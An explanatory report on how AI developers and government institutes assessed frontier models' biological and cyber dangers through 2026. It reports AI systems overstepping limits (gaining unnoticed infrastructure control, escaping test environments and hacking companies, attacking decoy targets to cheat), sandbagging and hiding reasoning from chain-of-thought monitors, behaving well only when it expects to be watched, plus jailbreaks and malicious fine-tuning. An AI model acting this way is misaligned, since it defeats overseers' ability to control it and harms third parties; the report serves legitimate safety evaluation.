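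Their findings do not fit the High threshold well, because the people who gained most were not novices. High covers novices and Critical covers new threats, so neither level covers experts working on known threats. OpenAI had found the same problem in its own threat modelling, where outside specialists warned that the model might directly help experts create, modify and use known biological weapons. OpenAI said it had nonetheless put protections against this danger in place before launch. It had less reason to consider Critical, because the firm Signature Science tested whether the model could help design new biological threats and found no significant uplift over existing resources.

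OpenAI also tested novices with the safeguards on. Contractors with science or engineering backgrounds outside biology took hour-long quizzes on producing anthrax and the plant toxin abrin. On abrin, they averaged 44.7% with only search engines and other ordinary resources, and 50.5% with ChatGPT agent. On anthrax, they averaged 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, and found none. This is modest evidence that the finished product did not greatly increase what a novice could learn in an hour. The study provides little evidence about the model without safeguards, or about the persistent attacker in OpenAI's threat model.

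### Biology after ChatGPT agent

OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary High rating in August 2025 and was still using the word "precautionarily" thirteen months later. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated its new flagship model as High in biology but acknowledged that laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

Astra passed the warning level on three of OpenAI's four tests for High. It scored 56% on virology troubleshooting, compared with about 31% for an expert at the 80th percentile, and 48% on finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, compared with an expert score of 36%. It scored only 63% on tacit knowledge, largely because it refused so many questions. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper bound, which raised the score to 90%, above the 80% warning level. But two of these three tests may now be too easy, and OpenAI was considering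 retiring them.

Astra scored 41% on the older protocol test, or 45% with refusals counted as correct, close to the median scientist's 42%. More than a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's best model was still only about average among scientists at repairing a published protocol. This helps explain why OpenAI has kept calling the rating a precaution, but it doesn't show that the model is safe, because a novice would gain a great deal from an average scientist's help.

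To check whether Astra reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI tested whether it could predict the results of real experiments, many of them unpublished. In one test, it had to rank how well newly described bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of different mammals. A version of Astra with its refusals removed scored 0.45, well below the warning level of 0.75. Astra also scored below the warning level on the other three tests. OpenAI called the warning levels preliminary and based the newest ones partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It was also retiring an earlier test, partly because some versions of the model had inferred from a variable name that each question had only one right answer.

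SecureBio's results were more worrying. Astra produced the first response SecureBio had seen that earned full marks for getting round DNA suppliers' screening, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would be efficient or reliable in practice.

### How cybersecurity reached Critical

OpenAI's findings changed much faster in cybersecurity. According to Particle News, GPT-5 solved 27% of a set of hacking challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% that November. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. It later treated the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, as High in both cybersecurity and biology. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* described them as a meaningful advance in cybersecurity, but below the top level.

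In early August, OpenAI found that it could not rule out that Astra met its Critical threshold. It based this finding on a few days of test results and on expert assessments, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, the first time the company had put any model at that level.

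Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* gave GPT-5.6 Sol's score as 78.5%. Because Astra might have seen the published flaws during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that let a web page run commands on the browser user's computer, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

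This evidence is much stronger than anything OpenAI has published on biology, because a working attack on real software is itself the dangerous act, while a quiz about laboratory protocols is several steps away from a weapon. The remaining gap is breadth, since the threshold refers to "many" well-defended critical systems and the expert tests that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge how well those results would apply to other targets, and it chose the stricter rating.

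### Why OpenAI could release a Critical model

Under the framework, OpenAI may release a model rated High or Critical once it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it also requires such safeguards during development, even if it never plans a release.

For Astra, OpenAI had to guard against attackers who might use the model and against the model acting without permission. OpenAI's agents had already acted without permission in July, when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Astra was not involved in that incident, but Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reported that an experimental version of the model had gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during testing, and that staff had not noticed immediately.

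OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It kept larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer, and restarted the biggest on August 28. It encrypted saved copies of the model and required new versions to pass alignment tests before staff could use them. Automated monitors checked all of Astra's tool use inside the company and alerted people who could stop it.

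For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more hacking requests. The model refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers provided further protection, and accounts that OpenAI considered risky got a more cautious version of the model. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work, and it planned to extend this access through Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. Everyone else got a model that would review code for security problems but, as The Indian Express reported, would not write demonstration attacks.

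The rollout began on September 3, less than four weeks after OpenAI first said it could not rule out Critical. According to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that Astra had gone through a voluntary White House review and that officials had not asked for changes to the safety measures, but this falls well short of official approval.

OpenAI's evidence that Astra would stay within its permissions came largely from tests with decoy targets. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left nearby infrastructure exposed, so that they could cheat by attacking it instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning that an absence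 of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable, partly because models can recognise tests.

Monitoring is supposed to catch what those tests miss, but Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, Sol. Many of OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In a test of dangerous knowledge, OpenAI told Astra to get questions wrong on purpose and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. UK AISI also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring.

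OpenAI had instructed Astra to cheat in these tests, so they do not show that it would cheat unprompted. Monitors that could also see the model's actions did far better in some settings, and caught every attack on the decoys. But the result also weakens the capability findings, because when OpenAI concludes that a model is below Critical in biology, it assumes that the model tried its best.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had raised a more basic objection to the framework, that nobody could tell what level of assurance would be enough. Astra's release supports the objection, because OpenAI published a refusal rate of 91.5% but did not say what rate would have stopped the launch. Outsiders can see that Astra's safeguards improved on Sol's, but not why OpenAI considered the improvement enough when Astra is a far more capable tool for attackers.

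The same critic was fairly unconcerned about misuse of models that stay on a company's servers, because small-scale misuse would probably come first, someone would notice, and the company could take the model down. On that view, releasing a model now is acceptable partly because the company can withdraw it later. The argument is reasonable for crimes that start small, but it depends on early detection and a company willing to act. It is much weaker if the first serious misuse is a major attack.

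### The models after Astra

OpenAI did not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The decision is the best evidence that OpenAI's review can stop a launch, though it was not a withdrawal. It also shows that one version's results guarantee little about the next, because OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra much improved at staying within scope.

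By then OpenAI had changed how it trains and approves models. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and tests the sealed environment by having its strongest models try to break out. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If it publishes them, they could partly answer the complaint about assurance.

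OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical, offering it only to selected security companies, corporate security teams and other trusted defenders. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reported that researchers had used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla classed as high severity and began to fix. They also used it to develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In decoy tests the model stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. By keeping the model from everyone, OpenAI would have given up the benefit of the Firefox repairs, but the Linux results show how much damage an attacker could do with it.

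On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that both models were Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, but only Astra reached High in AI self-improvement. No model OpenAI had previously released to the public had reached that level.

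| Model | Date | OpenAI's finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | Medium overall, under the 2023 framework | Public release |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | High in biology, as a precaution | Public release with biology safeguards |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | High in biology, as a precaution | Public release with biology safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | Release with cyber safeguards |
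| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Mid-2026 | High in cybersecurity and biology | Release with safeguards fitted to each model |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology, as a precaution | Public release; advanced cyber functions for vetted users |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026 | Safety standards not met | Held back before release |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Autumn 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity | Selected defenders only |
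| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology and AI self-improvement | Public release; fewest cyber refusals for a small approved group |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology; below High in AI self-improvement | Public release with safeguards |

OpenAI reached its self-improvement finding by having GPT-6.2 Astra diagnose failed research experiments, write faster code for the company's chips and speed up the training of a small language model. OpenAI is concerned that a model that helps with research could tamper with test results or training data in ways that look like ordinary work, and that the damage might surface only in later models. It is also concerned that such a model might steal passwords or copies of a model's weights.

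Other results were worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the card at length on his blog, thezvi, noted that the new models were at first easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI made them refuse more high-risk requests to compensate. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests was better at hiding its reasoning from monitors. In response, OpenAI tightened access and planned to give the version with the fewest cyber refusals only to a small, separately approved group. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached High in self-improvement, but he did not think the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they mattered most.

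Mowshowitz also doubted the biology results. OpenAI's tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised OpenAI's tests and deliberately underperformed. This is a guess, and evaluators using different tests can easily reach different conclusions about the same model. But OpenAI had already admitted with GPT-6 Astra that it could not reliably detect this kind of underperformance, so it can't easily rule out his explanation. OpenAI has begun to plan for a model that reaches Critical in biology, starting with four detailed scenarios of how such a model might cause harm.

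## What have Google, other companies and makers of open-weight models concluded?

Google's critical capability levels correspond to Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds. Each level describes the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm without safeguards. Google also sets a lower alert threshold for each level, to warn staff that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment.

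### How Google's levels and alerts work

The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has five critical levels.

| Area | What a model at the critical level does |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cybersecurity | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
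| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research, acceleration | Speeds up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates |
| AI research, automation | Does all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

For the first three, Google compares the model with a world without generative AI. This works much like OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

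When a model sets off an alert, Google's staff work out how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response, which usually means more safeguards. If they decide the model is still far from that level and the risk remains acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead. Moving it is reasonable when a test has turned out to be too easy, but this option means an alert does not commit Google to much.

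In April 2026 Google added two "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to evade basic oversight and to discover and use facts about where it is running.

Google treats a model below all these levels as acceptable. If a model reaches a misuse level, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it outside the company, and a critical level also requires a safety case. Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will offer the model, how often people have misused similar models and what rival models already allow. If an equally capable rival model has weak safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. A company that relies on such arguments can end up matching its least careful competitor. Anthropic requires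 board approval to rely heavily on them, while Google treats them as an ordinary part of the assessment.

### From Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.1

In early 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing the model's safety evaluations. Fortune reported that, according to AI governance experts, this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google called the accusation inaccurate. It later published a six-page model card, and one expert described the card's safety information as "meager".

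*Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the cyber alert but had not reached a critical level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, also set off the alert for weapons. Google treated this as a reason for precaution (*Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 2025), much as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent two weeks earlier.

In November 2025, Google based its cyber assessment of Gemini 3 Pro on the cost of an attack. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, staff studied several real high-impact attacks, and specialists estimated what each step had cost. They then considered how far AI could reduce those costs. This method can detect a danger that OpenAI's definition of High might miss, because a model that cannot carry out a whole attack may still make its most expensive step cheap. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had again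 reached the alert level for cyber but not the critical level. It found the model's information on weapons accurate and sometimes usable, but generally too incomplete to help an attacker significantly.

Gemini 3.1 Pro got the same cyber result in February 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document. Three successive Pro models had therefore set off the cyber alert, but Google had not found that any of them had reached the level itself. The alert is meant to go off before the danger arrives, but after eight months outsiders could learn little from it about when that would be.

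### Gemini 4 Argon

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new flagship on September 30, 2026, as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding it from the public for now. The first users were members of the Fairwind Program, which Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* describes as a scheme for governments and trusted partners.

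Google had trained Gemini 4 Argon to find, confirm and repair serious software flaws on its own. It said the model had already found one that exposed personal information in software used by hospitals around the world, and that other frontier models had missed it. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* quotes Google's plan to give trusted defenders and its own staff a version without cyber guardrails. Google also planned to open the model to paying developers and top-tier subscribers once it had improved the safeguards. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release.

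Google updated Argon's model card on October 13 and published a 217-page safety report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes the report's main finding, that Google "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three of its levels: the critical level for cyberattacks, the critical level for weapons (because of the biological information the model can give) and the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness.

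This finding is weaker than it first appears, because Google said only that it could not rule out that Argon was "approaching" the three levels. It did not say that Argon had reached any of them, or even that it could not rule this out. By contrast, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and Anthropic that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1. The finding on stealth is weaker still, because by Google's definition, even reaching that level would mean only that Google could not rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control.

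OpenAI and Google define their thresholds differently and use different tests, so the different labels don't show that Argon is less dangerous than Astra. Hindustan Times reported that the two models tied at 68% on CWE-bench, a test of repairing security flaws. Repairing flaws is a different task from exploiting them, but the tie is another reason not to rank the models by their companies' labels.

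Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Four weeks later, Anthropic determined that it had met its own threshold for faster AI development. Both findings may be right, since the companies may be using AI to different degrees. But the thresholds are also defined differently. Google's critical level refers to "substantially" faster progress without giving a number, while Anthropic's refers to a doubling.

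The evidence on Argon's own conduct is harder to interpret. According to Engadget, The Wall Street Journal reported in September that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies. Argon also recognised tests much more often than earlier Gemini models. In a passage that thezvi quotes, it reasoned that hijacking a compiler (the program that turns source code into runnable software) would make it a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper, and that it must not hijack it. Argon behaved well in that case, but apparently at least in part because it expected researchers to be watching.

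Google monitors Argon's written reasoning and avoids training directly against those monitors, since that could teach the model to hide its intentions. Argon could often evade this monitoring when it had a reason to, although evading it hurt performance on hard tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, found nothing in the report to suggest an imminent catastrophe, but complained that he often could not tell what a score meant. He also noticed that Google varied which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead.

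| Model | Date | Google's finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Cyber alert reached; no critical level reached | Public release |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Weapons alert reached | Release to subscribers with precautionary safeguards |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Cyber alert reached; no critical level reached | Public release |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Cyber alert reached; critical cyber level not reached | Public release |
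| Gemini 4 Argon | September–October 2026 | Could not rule out approaching the critical cyber and weapons levels and the tracked stealth level | Trusted defenders first; wider access planned with safeguards |

### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI also test for these hazards, but their published conclusions are hard to compare with a rating such as High or CB-1.

When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, it said the model fell within safe margins on the frontier risks it had measured, given how Meta was deploying it. Meta was judging the model with its safeguards in place and running on Meta's own servers, so a model that OpenAI's method would rate High could still be within Meta's margins.

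xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) divides the dangers into malicious use and loss of control. Under the risk framework that xAI published that month, a main condition for release was that the model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. This is a safeguards finding, which leaves open how much Grok could help someone who gets past the refusals. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also covers the model's abilities in weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. Such results matter more as the models improve. The later Grok 4.7 tied with Astra and Argon on the test of repairing security flaws, which is a good reason to want a cyber determination for Grok as detailed as the one OpenAI published for Astra.

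The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, an outside assessment of AI companies, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. It gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. The grades concern how companies manage and disclose risk, so they don't establish how dangerous a company's models are.

Some developers have released models without publishing any relevant tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) listed more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1. The lack of evaluations is not evidence that R1 was safe. The lack of testing also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because a developer that finds and reports a danger invites calls for withdrawal that it could have avoided by not testing.

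### Why open weights change the finding

DeepSeek's R1 is an open-weight model, so users can train it further, and a modest amount of training can remove its refusals. Google acknowledges in its framework that releasing a model's weights may let people remove its safeguards and access any dangerous abilities it has.

A developer that wants to release weights therefore can't rely on a finding that its safeguards work. It has to show that the model would be acceptable without them, even after an attacker has trained it for misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that developers cannot recall open-weight models, so they have to judge the risk correctly before release. Anthropic, by contrast, kept the option of changing the protections on Claude Opus 4 as it learned more.

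Google's framework recommends strong security for the weights of models at the critical levels, but Google may set that recommendation aside if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. Google publishes the Gemma series of open models, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemma 4 from April 2026.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released two open-weight reasoning models called gpt-oss. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the models as they thought a skilled attacker would. They describe this method, "malicious fine-tuning", in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

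OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, while letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in which it could write and run code. They then compared the trained models with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other open-weight models.

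Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High in both fields. It might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

The method was good because it measured what an attacker could make of the model. OpenAI also had more expertise and computing power than most attackers, which makes the result more reassuring. But the comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI had already described the models before ChatGPT agent as on the cusp of High in biology. The comparison with other open models concerns marginal risk. It shows that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download, but not that the existing models were safe. The weights will also still be in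 circulation when attackers have better training methods and software tools than OpenAI had in 2025.

### Chinese open-weight models

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

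That large gap matters to a business choosing a chatbot, but it matters less for judging what a determined attacker could do, because someone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. The difference in ability is more informative, and suggests that DeepSeek's models were less useful for hacking than the best American ones. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American models.

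UK AISI estimated in 2026 that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed models by only four to seven months on cyber tasks.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), using yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line, and said that firmer conclusions would need more detailed study. Anthropic and OpenAI said similar things about their own models in the summer of 2025. But the laboratory's findings covered other developers' models as well as its own, and did not oblige those developers to do anything.

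### What anyone can do after an open release

Hosts, governments and developers can still make a released model harder to get and use.

Hosts probably have the most immediate influence. A site that distributes models can delete the files, which stops casual downloads but doesn't affect existing copies or mirrors. A cloud company can refuse to run the model for customers, or run it behind classifiers and account checks. These restrictions reach most users of the largest models, who rent access because the models need expensive servers. But a well-funded attacker can buy or rent the hardware and run a private copy, and hosts have no control over smaller models run on ordinary computers.

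A government can ban the model from official systems, pressure hosts or punish people who use it to do harm. It can also protect the likely targets, for example by requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders or by getting software flaws fixed quickly. Protecting targets works whichever model an attacker uses, so it is more durable than a ban on one model.

The developer of an open-weight model can shut down its own hosted version and stop issuing updates. It generally can't revoke a standard open-source licence, and a malicious user would ignore a new licence anyway. Its main remaining option is to keep the next model's weights private. It can also remove dangerous material from the training data before a release, which leaves less for an attacker to recover.

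UK AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months gives a rough idea of how long withdrawing a closed model could keep a cyber ability out of reach. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. If the lag holds, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would appear between early January and early April 2027. Withdrawing Astra on launch day would have gained at most four to seven months. Withdrawing it two months later would have gained two to five months, and after April withdrawal might gain nothing.

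In practice the gain could be smaller, because other companies offer closed models with similar abilities, although an attacker would have to get past their safeguards. It could also be larger, because developers of open models sometimes train on the answers of closed ones, and taking a leading model offline might slow them down. The estimate is an average over test tasks, so an open model could catch up sooner on one dangerous skill and much later on another.

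OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Almost four months later, its open-weight model gpt-oss still did worse than o3 in biology, even after training designed to make it dangerous. Open-weight models therefore probably lagged closed ones in biology by at least that long in the summer of 2025, but the tests cannot show how long the lag is now. Even a few months could be useful if defenders spend them repairing software or improving DNA screening, and that affects how much a withdrawal would help.

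## What have government institutes found, and what do they decline to judge?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge their own models and earn money by keeping them in service. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, have no products to sell, and developers often let them test models before release. They are the obvious places to look for an independent verdict on whether a model should stay in use.

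### How the institutes get access

UK AISI is a research organisation that the British government set up in 2023. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American government's measurement agency. Both were called AI Safety Institutes until 2025.

Anyone can test a model that is already public. UK AISI's first published results, announced in its *Fourth progress report*, came from tests of public models in April 2024. To test a model before release, or with its safeguards switched off, an institute needs the developer's help. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the two bodies as voluntary. Under its agreement, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent and built an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on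 other websites.

A voluntary agreement gives an institute no right to demand access to a model or block its release. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes UK AISI's work as helping companies "make risk-aware deployment decisions", which leaves the decisions with the companies. Governments can stop a model in other ways, as the US government did when it forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. CAISI reviewed the safeguards on one of them, Claude Fable 5.

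### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its October release and OpenAI's o1 before its December release. They gave each company their early findings before launch, and published their reports four weeks after Sonnet's release and two weeks after o1's.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes compared the model with the previous Sonnet and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o to see how much it added to what people could already use. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* does not cover safeguards, and it adds the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison.

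| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

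Neither model was much more capable than existing ones. On the American hacking challenges, o1 solved every problem that any other model solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of the others did. On most other tests, it did about as well as existing models or worse. The institutes tested an early version that had trouble using software tools, so a better-tuned version might have scored higher.

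The scores are also less precise than they look. In November, UK AISI reported that the upgraded Sonnet solved 36% of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, but in December it reported 46% for the same model. There were only 13 tasks at that level, so solving one more would raise the score by almost eight points.

The American institute tested biology with multiple-choice questions about practical research. Sonnet scored well below human experts on most of them, but it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when the testers gave it specialised software. The results for o1 were similar. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings on either model. Both institutes got past Sonnet's safeguards without much difficulty.

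In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to take the results as an indication of whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release", and they repeated the warning for o1. They had tested a narrow set of abilities for a limited time, and users would probably find ways to get better performance from the models. They also said that anyone judging the size and likelihood of a risk would need to consider many factors outside their tests. Neither Sonnet's weak safeguards nor its modest hacking scores therefore settled whether it was safe or whether Anthropic should have held it back.

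### How models compared with experts by 2025

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results from two years of testing on more than 30 systems. It compares the best models of each period with human specialists.

UK AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biology experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model's score was 60% higher than theirs, or roughly 61%. Models did even better on questions about experiments that had gone wrong. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions in this group, and the best models scored almost 90% higher, which would be a little over 80%. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts at diagnosing problems from photographs of laboratory work, which had been one of the clearest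 remaining advantages of having a trained person present.

These results look far more alarming than OpenAI's finding that ChatGPT agent scored below the median expert on a test about errors in published protocols. The tests differ, and whether a model beats an expert depends heavily on which questions the expert had to answer. A biologist who scores 38% on a broad set of questions may still be excellent in her own specialty.

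UK AISI also tested whether models could write usable instructions for experiments. Graders scored the instructions out of ten, and anything below five lacked some essential step. Models first produced feasible instructions in late 2024, and UK AISI checked some of them in a laboratory. In a separate study, people without scientific training tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rates differ by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have.

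UK AISI also reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. These studies went beyond written tests, but UK AISI gave few details, and the heaviest users may have succeeded because they were more determined. Models still struggled to design plasmids (circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish.

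In cybersecurity, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and about half of them by 2025. That year, UK AISI tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which usually requires a person with more than ten years of experience. Models still struggled with longer attacks. In a nine-stage attack on a simulated network, they made progress on the first stage but rarely completed the second or third.

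UK AISI thought it had probably underestimated what the models could do. When its staff spent two weeks improving the software around one model, the model's score on hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. But UK AISI did not set out to compare particular models or developers, so its results are of little use for judging which products are dangerous. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that the findings are neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risk, and that UK AISI did not intend to recommend policy. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* also noted that the institute was careful on this last point.

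### Simulated attacks in 2026

The difficulty with long attacks did not last. In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps to go from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, which UK AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the test's network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given a way in. It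 could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in six of ten attempts, up from three. It also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed, in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the increase from three to six could partly be luck. The second simulation is better evidence of real improvement because no model had finished it before.

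OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones three times in ten, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet GPT-5.5's launch did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. That is some reason not to treat a high score as a prediction of disaster, though the absence of one in the first weeks doesn't show that the risk was acceptable.

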